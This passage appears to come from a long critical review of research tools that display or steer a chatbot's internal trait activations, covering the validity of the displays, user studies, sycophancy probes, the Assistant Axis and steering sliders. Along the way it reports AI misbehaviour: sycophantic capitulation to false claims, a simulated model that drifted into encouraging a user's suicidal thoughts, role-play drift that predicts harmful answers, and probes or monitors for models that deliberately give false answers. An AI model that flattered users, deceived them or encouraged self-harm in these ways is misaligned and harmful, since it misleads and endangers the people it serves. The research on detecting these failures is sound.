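| Chatbot | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Traits | Empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, sycophancy, hallucination, toxicity | Empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication, roboticness |
| Where the score is read | End of the system prompt | End of the system prompt, then end of each user message |
| Layer | 20 | 11 |
| Test prompts per trait | 25 | 100 |
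| R² | 0.34 to 0.90 | At least 0.90 for every trait |
| Participants | 80 | 246 |

The raw scores come from projecting an activation onto the trait vector, and their ranges differ between traits. For the 2026 system, the team simulated conversations under prompts designed to push each trait as high or as low as possible, and recorded the highest and lowest scores. The system divides positive scores by the highest score and negative scores by the lowest. In a hypothetical example where empathy scores ranged from −0.6 to 2.4, a raw score of 1.2 would become 50% "empathetic", and a raw score of −0.3 would become 50% "unempathetic", although it is only a quarter as far from zero. A bar at 50% means that the score is half as far from zero as the researchers' most extreme example in that direction, not that half of the replies will show the trait.

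The scores appear as a sunburst, a circular chart with two rings. The inner ring groups traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (grey). In the outer ring, each trait has a wedge that extends further from the centre as the score rises, so the chart for a chatbot with extreme traits has a jagged outline. Hovering over a wedge shows a definition and a percentage.

In 2025, the chart showed what the system prompt alone would produce. The 2026 version recalculates the chart after every user message and adds a panel that plots one trait turn by turn. Under each message, a label such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" shows which trait's score has changed most since the previous turn. Clicking on a turn in the panel shows that turn's chart and scrolls the chat to the message, so users can look for the cause of the change.

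### What the validation figures cover

In the first system, R² was only 0.34 for hallucination, which Karny and colleagues think is because hallucination is hard to produce on demand. R² was 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.73 to 0.90 for the other five traits. The second system leaves out hallucination, which removes the lowest score, but R² for sycophancy also rose to at least 0.90.

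These figures show that the score tracks the system prompt. A prompt written to express toxicity at level 8 describes toxic behaviour fairly openly, and the score is high when the model has just read such a description. The test doesn't cover the chatbot's replies, because the system takes its reading before the reply begins. A human check in 2026 also left out the replies. Three people, one of them an author, rated 60 of the system prompts, and their ratings came within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale, which confirms that Claude wrote suitable prompts. Nobody compared the scores with people's ratings of the conversations.

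The 2025 paper also reports that short system prompts got more extreme scores than long ones with the same meaning, and that scores were unstable unless the prompt used complete, punctuated sentences. The study therefore required participants to write that way, but people who configure a chatbot at home often won't.

For the 2026 system, the team also tested whether scores change during a conversation, using messages that Claude wrote to bring out one trait at a time. With the chatbot in its assistant role, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while those meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The chatbot may not have become more sycophantic, or it may have done so without the score reflecting it. Either way, a user watching for sycophancy would rarely see the wedge grow.

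Sycophancy may not be a single trait either. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), by the same three researchers, separates two kinds. In the factual kind, the chatbot corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure. In the opinion kind, it drops a neutral position and sides with the user. The researchers trained a probe on each kind and measured how often it ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the 2026 display, the probe trained on facts scored 0.91 on facts but 0.61 on opinions. The steering vectors for the two kinds were close to perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.11 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). On Google's Gemma-3-12B the cosine was 0.84, so the two vectors pointed in similar directions.

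A single gauge could still work, since a probe trained on both kinds scored 0.92 on each, but its training examples have to include both. A gauge built mostly from flattery about opinions could stay low while the chatbot agrees with a user's wrong date. The gauge also has to avoid mistaking sincere agreement for sycophancy. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges, in discussing its own sycophancy probes, that both kinds of agreement echo the user, and a probe that picks up the echo cannot separate them.

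The charts also treat "honest" as the opposite of "sycophantic", so a score below zero lengthens the "honest" wedge. But traits with opposite meanings may not correspond to opposite directions in the model's activations. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism in a small Qwen model and had the model split $100 with another player. Adding the vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Subtracting it made the model only slightly more selfish, and subtracting more of it made the model more generous again. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Similarly, a low sycophancy score may indicate only that the sycophancy pattern is absent, which is less than most people would understand by "honest".

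Sun and Zhang also found that a trait can change in the model's words without changing in its actions. When they steered the model towards forgiveness in a game about trusting someone who had betrayed it, a judge rated its replies as more forgiving. But the model sent the other player less money, around $30, while writing warmly about rebuilding confidence. Persona vectors come from replies that a judge has sorted by how they read, so they may capture how a model talks better than how it acts.

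### Eighty people design a chatbot

In the 2025 study, 80 people recruited online each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. They predicted its traits and then chatted with it for ten minutes. About half saw the sunburst before chatting, while the others saw only a list of trait definitions. Everyone could go back and revise the prompt.

Participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits. The researchers counted each end of a scale as a trait and left out "toxic" because no chatbot scored above zero on it. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and less serious. The researchers call this an optimism bias.

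Some of this gap may come from the scales. A participant who chose 9 out of 10 for empathy gets a converted value of 0.8. If the chatbot's score is 0.5, the participant counts as too optimistic, but that score depends on how extreme the researchers' most empathetic prompt was. With a milder prompt at the top of the scale, the same chatbot might have scored 0.8. Karny and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that converting coarse ratings may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended. Participants did better at ranking, which doesn't depend on where the scale ends. For all fifteen traits, those who expected more of a trait generally got a chatbot that scored higher on it. The correlation for empathy was 0.68.

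The chart had little effect on what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 versions of the prompt on average, compared with 1.58 in the control group. The two groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores, and those who saw the chart were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. Yet they rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

One statistically significant difference was that participants who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more at the end (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the control group; p = .042). The evidence that the chart caused this difference is weak, although the paper presents it as the cause. Trust did not rise significantly more in the chart group than in the control group (p = .437). The chart group had also reported somewhat more trust before seeing any chart, though that difference could easily be chance.

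The result also comes from a table of ten tests, and the other nine were not significant. If there were no real effects, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests would give p < .05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Three of the ten only checked that the groups started out alike, and leaving those out lowers the chance to about 30%. These figures are approximate because the questions overlap, but chance alone could produce a single p of .042.

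Even if users' trust did rise, that would not clearly be good, because nothing in the study suggests that the chatbots deserved more trust. In the one anecdote that favours the chart, a participant asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, noticed that the chart gave them little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot.

### A live display

The 2026 study was larger and better designed. Each of the 246 participants had one session with a helpful assistant and another with a bold character willing to play any role, and half met the assistant first. Nobody saw a display in the first session, which provided a baseline for each person. In the second, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a static sunburst computed from the system prompt, and 80 saw the live version.

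In each session, participants read the system prompt and rated the chatbot on six scales from −10 to +10. They then chatted for ten minutes and rated it again. The main outcome was calibration error, the gap between a person's ratings and the chatbot's trait scores, with both converted to run from −1 to 1:

calibration error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

An error of 0.6 can come from missing all six traits by 0.6, or from getting five exactly right and missing the sixth by about 1.5, because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

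Without a display, people predicted the chatbot's scores poorly. In the first session, their error before chatting was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character. After ten minutes of conversation, it was 0.63 and 0.71 against the same scores, and 0.64 and 0.69 against the chatbot's average over the conversation. For comparison, if a chatbot's six scores were all 0.5 above or below zero, someone who left every slider in the middle would have an error of 0.5.

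In the second session, people with a display had lower error than people without one. The paper reports a difference in average score of d = −0.36, where d is the gap between groups in standard deviations. With a gap of that size, the average person with a display does better than about 64% of people without one. The live display also led to lower error than the static one (d = −0.32, p = .037), and displays helped mainly in conversations with the role-playing character.

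The figure of −0.36 combines both displays. If the two effects are on roughly the same scale, simple algebra gives a reduction in error of about 0.52 standard deviations for the live display and about 0.20 for the static one. With about 80 people in each group, a difference of 0.20 could easily arise by chance, so the evidence that displays help people judge a whole conversation comes mostly from the live one.

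People without a display rated their own ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher than before on a seven-point scale (p = .046), while ratings in the groups with displays didn't rise significantly. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays temper overconfidence. But this conclusion rests on comparing each group with its own starting point, and a significant rise in one group but not in another is not by itself evidence that the groups differ.

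Trust also rose in the group without a display (by 0.27, p = .014). In the 2025 study, however, the people with the chart ended up more trusting. The two studies used different tasks and chatbots, but they give no reason to expect this kind of display to shift trust in a particular direction.

### Scoring people against the gauge

Participants with a display had lower calibration error, but this error is measured against the trait score, which the sunburst shows on the screen. If the live chart had instead plotted the temperature in six cities, relabelled as empathy, toxicity and so on, people who had watched it for ten minutes would still have reported its average values more accurately than people who had never seen it. Their "calibration error" would have been lower even though they had learned nothing about the chatbot.

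Karny and colleagues largely accept this for the ratings people gave before chatting. The sunburst was next to the rating form, and they describe those ratings as primarily a comprehension check. But they defend the ratings made after chatting, arguing that no single chart contained the answer because participants had to judge behaviour over the whole conversation by combining many readings with what they had seen in the chat.

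Participants in the live group seem to have combined information from several turns rather than copying the last chart on the screen. If they had copied it, they should have been especially close to the chatbot's final scores, but the live display did not do significantly better than the static one on that measure. Its advantage appeared only when participants were compared against the average.

But combining readings still amounts to reading the display, and someone who had watched the six temperatures could do it too. The question made people more likely to rely on the display because it asked them to rate each trait's "activation level", the quantity on the chart. People without a display had to guess what that meant. According to the methods section, participants also weren't told whether to judge the start, the end or the average of the conversation. People in the live group reported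 consulting the display more while rating than people in the static group did (d = 0.46).

The study shows that ordinary people can read this chart, follow it while chatting and remember roughly what it showed, even with six traits changing at once. Whether they also understood the chatbot better depends on whether the scores describe its behaviour, and the first session gives some reason to doubt that they do. Karny and colleagues interpret the high error after chatting to mean that text alone leaves people with a false picture of the model. But people could also have judged the behaviour reasonably well while the scores measured something else. That would explain why more experience with the chatbot didn't bring people's judgements closer to the scores.

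An independent standard would separate these explanations. Readers who had not seen the display could rate the transcripts, or participants could predict something checkable, such as whether the chatbot will accept a false claim in its next reply. A study could also use a sham display with plausible but meaningless movements to measure how much of the improvement comes from participants repeating what the chart shows.

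### The kind chatbot with a negative empathy score

One participant, P224, had the live display and talked to the role-playing character about making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator. The replies read as supportive, but the empathy score was below zero on every turn. It averaged −0.38 and fell to −0.64 on the sixth turn, where the interface flagged the change. P224 looked at the display but disregarded it, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded". P224 then called the chatbot very kind and gave it the maximum empathy rating, +1. The paper treats this as the largest possible miss on that trait.

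P224 may well have been right. The vector's negative end comes from replies to prompts with instructions to be detached and focus on facts. Practical advice about breaking into audiobook narration also focuses on facts, even when the chatbot gives it kindly, so the score could have fallen because the subject was practical.

Two other cases in the paper fit this explanation. P146 had the static chart, and the empathy score dropped from about +0.08 to −0.65 when the conversation turned to retirement accounts. P229 asked the live version about national politics and retirement savings, and the score averaged −0.46. P146 agreed with the lower score and found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", so the score can match what a reader sees. Three conversations are too few to show whether the score follows the subject or the chatbot's manner, but similar tools have confused the two. *On the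 Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that probes for deception in a larger Llama model separated deceptive from honest replies almost perfectly, but also responded to scenarios that were merely about deception.

Another problem is that the vector averages activations over whole replies, while the score uses the activation at the end of the user's message. The TalkTuner team found that directions taken from one place in the text were less effective at another. Because the score is computed before the reply, it also can't reflect a sympathetic sentence that the chatbot goes on to write.

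Karny and colleagues could answer that the score reveals a disposition that the text conceals. This makes sense for some traits. Sycophancy depends on how an answer compares with what the model would otherwise have said, and a reader who sees only the answer may be unable to tell. But a chatbot's empathy is mostly a matter of what it writes to the user. If every reply was kind, it is hard to say how the negative score was accurate, unless it predicted colder replies later on, which the study did not test. Zeng and colleagues' judge, which read only text, rated empathy as a strong default in both of their models. Those were different models, and they were answering imaginary patients, but the result makes a kind chatbot unsurprising.

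P234's case is less clear. This participant had the static chart and rated the assistant as mildly sycophantic (+0.5), but the score was −0.74 or lower, towards "honest", on ten of thirteen turns. The paper attributes the rating to P234 relying too much on the initial chart. But the assistant's system prompt instructed it always to obey the user, which is also a reason to suspect sycophancy.

### A gauge tested against behaviour

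The Assistant Axis is a single direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model has moved from its usual helpful character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* and compared it with models' behavior. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a range from fantastical characters to evaluators and reviewers, and the models' default character was near the evaluators and reviewers. The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

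How far the models drifted along this axis depended on the subject of the conversation. The researchers had other AI systems play the users, in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in those about emotional problems and in philosophical ones about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

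Lu and colleagues tested whether drift predicts harm by using 2,750 openings to put models into roles. After each opening, they measured the model's position on the axis and asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further an opening had moved the model from its default, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, which account for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but distance from that end was an ambiguous sign. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far away, yet the demon was much more harmful. A warning based on the axis would therefore often be a false alarm, though the absence of a warning would be useful reassurance. Karny and colleagues object that one axis gives users too little information about specific traits. Their six scores are more informative, but nobody has similarly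 tested them against harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct drift automatically. Whenever an activation's projection fell below a set floor, they added just enough of the direction to bring it back up to the floor. Doing this at several layers in two of the models reduced harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests. A company that can reliably detect harmful drift may have little reason to leave the correction to users. A display is more useful for traits on which people reasonably differ, such as formality or romance, and for users who want to check on the company. But a dishonest company could falsify the display, as Karny and colleagues point out, for example by showing less sycophancy than it measured.

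### Would reading the text work as well?

Lu and colleagues could predict much of the variation in a chatbot's position on the Assistant Axis from text. They used a small separate model, with no access to the chatbot's activations, to turn the user's latest message into numbers. Those numbers alone accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis.

A trait display might not need activations at all, since a second language model could read the conversation and rate it for empathy or sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated 838 conversations between people and chatbots on eight items first developed with human judges. Karny and colleagues decided against this approach because a text classifier describes only what is in the text. They argue that a model might prioritize pleasing the user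 over accuracy without any sign of this in its reply.

The evidence on whether activations reveal more than text is mixed, and it depends heavily on which text-based method they are compared with. Simple word statistics are the weakest such method. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared them with probes for catching unsafe items that a safety filter had missed, and the probes caught more in all six comparisons, by at least 21.6 percentage points. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) ran a similar comparison for sycophancy on four small reasoning models, looking for the sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong answer. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about earthquakes and volcanoes. The model reasoned correctly for four sentences, mentioned the village in the fifth, and switched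 to the user's answer.

| Model | Probe on activations | Word statistics | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

The probe clearly outperformed word counting on only one model. Duszenko suspects that Falcon, which has a different architecture, stores the relevant information outside the residual stream, where the probe could not detect it. A display that works on Llama could therefore do worse than word counting when used with another chatbot.

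Capable language models are a stronger baseline than word counts, and the clearest advantage of probes over them is that probes need much less computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes flagged risky conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, using a tiny fraction of the computation. It left open whether activations ever show something that text cannot. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters recognised harmful requests better than much larger language models that read the same requests.

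Results are mixed on whether a model's internals help reveal hidden behaviour, as Karny and colleagues argue. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work in which probes matched or beat text-based monitors at catching models that give deliberately false answers to unsafe requests, and other work in which access to internals did not help an AI agent that audits models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that adding probe scores to a monitor that already reads the text improves it only weakly, and made it worse on one dataset where the text was enough to establish the truth.

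For empathy, toxicity or romance, the text is usually enough, and a language model that reads it could point to the sentence behind its rating. Neither MIT study included a text-based chart, so nobody knows whether users would have done as well with one. The case for reading activations is stronger for sycophancy, but the MIT displays read them too early. Duszenko's probes could tell sycophantic from correct reasoning only 55 to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, compared with 73 to 78% at the sentence where the model committed itself (chance is 50%). Duszenko's models write out long reasoning and the MIT chatbots do not, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But if sycophancy forms while the model is writing, a gauge has to keep reading activations during the reply and cannot warn the user beforehand.

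## Sliders that change the model's internal state

Sliders let users adjust a chatbot's behavior by degrees. For example, users can set how expensive its restaurant suggestions should be or how formal an e-mail should sound. Two systems from 2026, Steerable Chatbots and DimSteer, offer sliders that work by steering the model's activations. TalkTuner's pins also change the chatbot's behavior, but they can only be on or off, while Karny and colleagues' displays show how a chatbot is likely to behave without letting users change it.

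### From slider position to steering strength

Activation steering adds α times a direction to the activations, so the slider's position only has to be converted to a value of α. Steerable Chatbots shows users a scale from −100 to 100, while the usable strengths for the model in its user study range from about −30 to 30. With a proportional conversion, a slider at 50 gives α = 0.5 × 30 = 15.

Deciding where the scale should end is harder. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to talking like a pirate, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 graded the replies. The behaviour peaked at low to moderate strengths and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell steeply throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. A user who moves an extraversion slider past the peak therefore gets a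 less extraverted chatbot, because the replies become incoherent.

The peak came at different strengths for different kinds of behaviour, and a few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, kept growing as the strength increased. Bas and Novak also found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045) between how well a behaviour steers and how far apart the average activations with and without it are. A designer therefore can't work out a slider's limits from the vector and has to find them by trial.

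Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, based their limits on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text and rises sharply when the text turns into gibberish. They divided the gain from steering by the growth in perplexity:

normalised effect = (effect at strength d − effect at 0) / (perplexity at d / perplexity at 0)

Suppose a strength of 15 produces a gain of 0.10 and raises perplexity by a quarter. The normalised effect is the gain divided by the relative increase in perplexity, or 0.10/1.25 = 0.08. If a strength of 40 produces a gain of 0.16 but quadruples perplexity, the normalised effect falls to 0.04, so the slider should stop well before 40. The usable range was about −10 to 10 for two of the five models tested and −30 to 30 for the other three.

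The value of α also means little without the length of the vector it multiplies. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, deal with this by shrinking every direction to length 1 and then scaling it to the activation:

new a = a + ‖a‖ × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the activation, and each slider has its own α and v. The sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5. At either end, the system adds a vector one and a half times as long as the activation. This is three times the relative strength that Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions in Claude. If the direction is at right angles to the activation, adding the vector turns the activation by about 56 degrees. Mallavarapu and Gu chose the limit by reading outputs at strengths up to 3 and judging where the text stopped being fluent and on task.

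### Steerable Chatbots: one preference at a time

Bo and colleagues built their sliders for everyday planning, such as choosing restaurants, gifts and recipes. The sliders run from budget to luxury, touristy to hipster, kids to adults, evening to morning, and Asian to American food. Cuisines don't really fit on a scale between two opposites, so the last slider has no setting for someone who wants Ethiopian food.

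To find the direction from budget to luxury, the team had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 replies suited to each kind of customer. They ran the replies through the model and trained linear probes to tell the two sets apart. The system uses the probes' weights as steering directions and adds them at many layers at once.

The team tested the sliders on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, using 30 real questions such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" To score replies for cost, they used a small language model to represent the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers, along with several hundred Yelp reviews of cheap and expensive places. The score was the reply's similarity to the expensive reviews minus its similarity to the cheap ones. On all five models, the score rose with the steering strength, and the normalised effect rose almost linearly within the usable range.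 The score measures only how much a reply reads like a review of an expensive restaurant, so a high score doesn't show that the recommended restaurant exists or is expensive.

A user's typed request can conflict with a slider's setting. When the team added typed preferences about cost to the questions, only the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, changed its replies significantly, so they chose it for the user study. In one example, a person planning a family camping trip asked for luxury. Without steering, the model suggested a spacious tent with several rooms. With steering towards budget, it suggested a range from simple pop-up tents to backpacking tents.

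Bo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a person with little money who types "I want to treat myself!" will get a treat they can afford. But the chatbot will seem to ignore the requests of a user who wants luxury and has forgotten about the slider.

The team built three versions, which differ in who sets the strength. In Select, the user moves a slider below the chat at any time. Calibrate sets the strength before the conversation by showing the user pairs of replies written at different strengths and asking which is better. If the strengths are −60 and 60 and the user slightly prefers the second reply, the first strength moves to the midpoint, 0. After two or three rounds, the system sets the strength to the average of the two.

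Learn adjusts the strength without a slider by estimating from each message how dissatisfied the user is and in which direction. For example, a complaint that the gifts are too expensive moves the strength towards budget. The chat shows the current setting, such as "40% budget".

### Did the chatbots match people's preferences?

Fourteen people from the United States and Canada tried all three versions and a chatbot with no steering. They first rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, then planned a holiday, bought a gift, looked for a restaurant and chose recipes, using a different chatbot for each task. The first two columns of the table show correlations, and the last shows the share of participants whose setting was on the same side of the scale as their stated preference.

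| Chatbot | Setting and replies | Stated preference and replies | Setting on the preferred side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 0.54 | 0.46 | 86% |
| Calibrate | 0.04 | 0.59 | 86% |
| Learn | 0.40 | 0.26 | 57% |
| Prompting only | – | 0.11 | – |

The steered chatbots' replies matched people's preferences better than those of the chatbot without steering. But Calibrate, the version with the best match, was also the one whose setting had almost no relationship to its replies. One participant's calibration ended at −75, far towards budget, although this person wanted something more luxurious and later typed requests such as "how about reputable or designer options". Typed corrections like this move the replies away from the setting and closer to the preference, so they account for at least some of Calibrate's match.

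Typing worked much worse in the chatbot without steering, possibly because nothing there reminded people which preference to mention. The study scored gift suggestions on cost, but someone asking for gift ideas might not have thought to mention money. A slider marked "budget" and "luxury" reminds people to consider cost, and a line of text asking about budget would too. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline was relatively weak.

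The correlations are also less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The paper reports p < .001 for Select's match with preferences, but with only 14 pairs of numbers, a correlation of 0.46 would give p of about .10. The calculation evidently counts each reply as a separate observation, even though all the replies in a conversation come from one person with one preference.

Even with direct control, two of the 14 participants first set the Select slider to the side opposite their stated preference. One participant suggested this could happen because the chatbot and the user may understand the scale differently.

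### Control and transparency in the ratings

Participants did not rate any of the three steered chatbots significantly higher than prompting for perceived control, satisfaction or likelihood of using it again, but they expected all three to remember their preferences better.

Bo and colleagues then compared prompting with each person's favourite chatbot, the one they were most likely to use again. Six people preferred Select, five Learn and three Calibrate, and nobody preferred prompting. People were more satisfied with their favourite than with prompting (p = .04), and the difference in perceived control narrowly missed significance (p = .05). This method favours steering because it compares each person's favourite of three steered chatbots with a single alternative, which would tend to produce a gap even if the ratings were random.

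The lack of an average difference may hide disagreement about how much control people want. In interviews, some participants liked the slider because they could fix one preference and discuss the rest, while others preferred Learn because they could say what they thought and let the chatbot adjust.

The study did not ask participants to rate transparency, so the evidence on it comes only from the interviews. One participant liked that Learn's percentage showed how the model was adjusting, another ignored it because it was too much information, and a third said it "felt judgy". A fourth said it helped them understand the chatbot's "mental model of the user's preferences", but this was a misunderstanding. A separate program computes the percentage from the wording of the user's messages, not from the model's activations, and the system then uses it to steer the model.

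### DimSteer: finding the sliders in the model's drafts

Mallavarapu and Gu's DimSteer, a tool for revising short texts, looks for differences among the model's drafts and makes sliders from them. A slider that a designer chooses in advance, such as one for cost, helps only if the user cares about cost.

When a user asks for a text, DimSteer has a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, write 30 different drafts. It averages the model's layer 21 activations over each draft, so each draft becomes one long list of numbers. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the three directions, all at right angles to each other, along which these lists vary most.

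Suppose, for example, that there were only four drafts, represented by the number pairs (0, 2), (2, 2), (4, 2) and (6, 2). Only the first number varies, so the main direction is (1, 0), and a slider built on it would move new drafts towards (0, 2) or (6, 2).

The method finds directions but doesn't show what they mean, so DimSteer sorts the 30 drafts by their position along each direction and gives a few from each end to another language model, Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B labels the difference in one or two words and identifies which end has more of the named quality, so that moving the slider to the right increases it. If two labels share a run of at least four letters, such as "Vivid" and "Vividness", the system drops the slider that accounts for less of the variation.

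For an announcement celebrating a project launch, the sliders were "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Tone". The first two are clear enough, but users can't tell from the label what more "Tone" would mean, so the interface also shows short samples from each end of the scale and highlights what changed in the draft.

The sliders come from differences between drafts, so a fault that all 30 drafts share will not produce one. If the model always writes overly cheerful announcements, the cheerfulness hardly varies, and the method will miss the change the user most wants. DimSteer lets users add a missing slider by typing its name, and five of the 16 people in the user study did so. It then computes the slider's direction as a difference of averages, much as Karny and colleagues did for their traits.

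In an earlier test of the method, eight people listed the style controls they would want for 20 writing tasks, making 245 requests in all. Of the sliders built from the top two directions, 73% matched a request, and they covered 44% of the requests, out of a possible 52% with two sliders per task. When the researchers applied the same analysis to the text of the drafts instead of the activations, the figures were 38% and 21%.

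### What sixteen writers thought of it

The user study had 16 participants, most of them aged 18 to 24 and daily users of AI writing tools. Each revised five drafts by typing instructions and the same five with sliders, using the same model. Four tasks, such as describing a night market or asking teammates to join an urgent call, were the same for everyone, and each participant chose the fifth. Participants were supposed to rely on the sliders in the slider condition, although DimSteer also accepts typed instructions. The table shows median ratings on a seven-point scale.

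| Measure | Typing | Sliders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 | < .001 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 | < .001 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 | < .001 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 | .513 |
| Text matched what I had in mind | 5 | 6 | .480 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.72 | 3.22 | not tested |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 | not tested |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding than typing instructions and finished faster with them. They also made more revisions with the sliders, taking roughly 43 seconds per slider change, compared with 98 seconds per typed instruction. The sliders appear to have saved people time working out what to ask for and how to phrase it.

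Nobody compared the quality of the finished texts. Participants stopped when they were satisfied, and they may have run out of things to try sooner with at most three ready-made sliders. Their ratings suggest they were about as happy with the results, but independent readers might have preferred one set.

Participants also rated how much control over style each interface gave them, but Mallavarapu and Gu do not report those ratings. The closest result comes from a choice at the end of the study. Nine people felt more in control of the text with the sliders and seven with typing, a split consistent with no average preference (p = .804). Overall, 11 preferred the sliders and five preferred typing (p = .21). For their own writing, eight would use the sliders and eight would type.

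The rule against typing probably reduced the sliders' score for control. Several people asked for both sliders and typing, and one who preferred typing valued "the freedom to explain what exactly I want". Even so, the study suggests that ease of use is not good evidence of control, since 14 of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort.

The sliders also changed things their labels didn't mention. Participants mostly agreed that the labels described the changes accurately (median 5), but were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described (median 4.5, not significantly above the neutral 4). Thirteen participants used the view that highlights changes.

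### Would people have thought of these changes themselves?

Mallavarapu and Gu give the most emphasis to a different result. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. The researchers conclude that people recognise a useful change more easily than they think of one. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the word, and liked the slider labelled "Dissonance".

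The effect is plausible, but the figure of 15 out of 16 probably exaggerates it. Several labels are obvious. Most people who want to improve an urgent message could come up with "Urgency" or "Directness". Participants had also written down what they wanted to change before seeing the sliders, and some published examples show they already had the idea. One asked for "more seriousness" and then recognised "Formality" as the word for it. Counting how often the sliders matched these notes would test the claim better than asking people afterwards, but the paper gives only examples.

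A smaller comparison in the paper gave a lower figure. Eight other people saw two sets of labels for each of the four shared tasks, one from DimSteer and one that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had suggested after reading the task. They said they would have thought of 52% of DimSteer's labels themselves, and 68% of Luna's. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 choices, but a margin this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time even if all the choices were independent. They found the two sets about equally useful (81% of DimSteer's labels and 84% of Luna's), though more of DimSteer's were both useful and unexpected (29%, compared with 17%). The comparison tested only the labels, since nobody moved a slider.

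### A slider with a fifteen-second delay

In DimSteer, new text appeared an average of 14.9 seconds after a slider change. Participants made 4.5 changes per task, so they may have spent about a third of their time waiting. They had to choose a position, wait, and compare the new draft with the old one, whereas people usually adjust a volume control while listening to the result. The system stores earlier drafts, so returning to a previous setting is immediate.

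Steering causes very little of this delay, since it only adds a vector at one layer for each token. The model took between 5.6 and 18.5 seconds to write the first drafts of the shared tasks on the same modest hardware, so most of the delay comes from writing the new text. Finding the sliders took another 8.8 seconds per task, and creating a custom one took 19.4 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten all of these times, but with any slider that affects a whole text, the model still has to write that text again.

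### When several sliders move at once

Bo and colleagues gave each participant only one slider at a time to keep the model stable. In a separate test without users, they steered cuisine and age together, choosing these two because their directions overlapped least. The combination worked, though the effect was slightly smaller at the extremes. Sliders whose directions overlap more interfere with each other.

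Suppose the unit-length directions for warmth and enthusiasm are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Moving the warmth slider to 2 adds (2, 0) to the activation, which raises its warmth score by 2 but also raises its enthusiasm score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the user lowers the enthusiasm slider to compensate, the warmth score falls too. To raise warmth by exactly 2 and leave enthusiasm unchanged, the user would have to set the warmth slider to about 3.1 and the enthusiasm slider to about −1.9. Few people would find that combination, and it uses more of the range in which the model still writes properly.

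*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) describes another cause of interference. Its system steers different traits at different layers, using a probe's weights as the direction for each trait. A probe for neuroticism at a late layer, for example, is trained on ordinary activations. If the extraversion slider changes the activations at an earlier layer, the late layer receives activations unlike any in the probe's training data, and the direction the probe learned may no longer be the right one.

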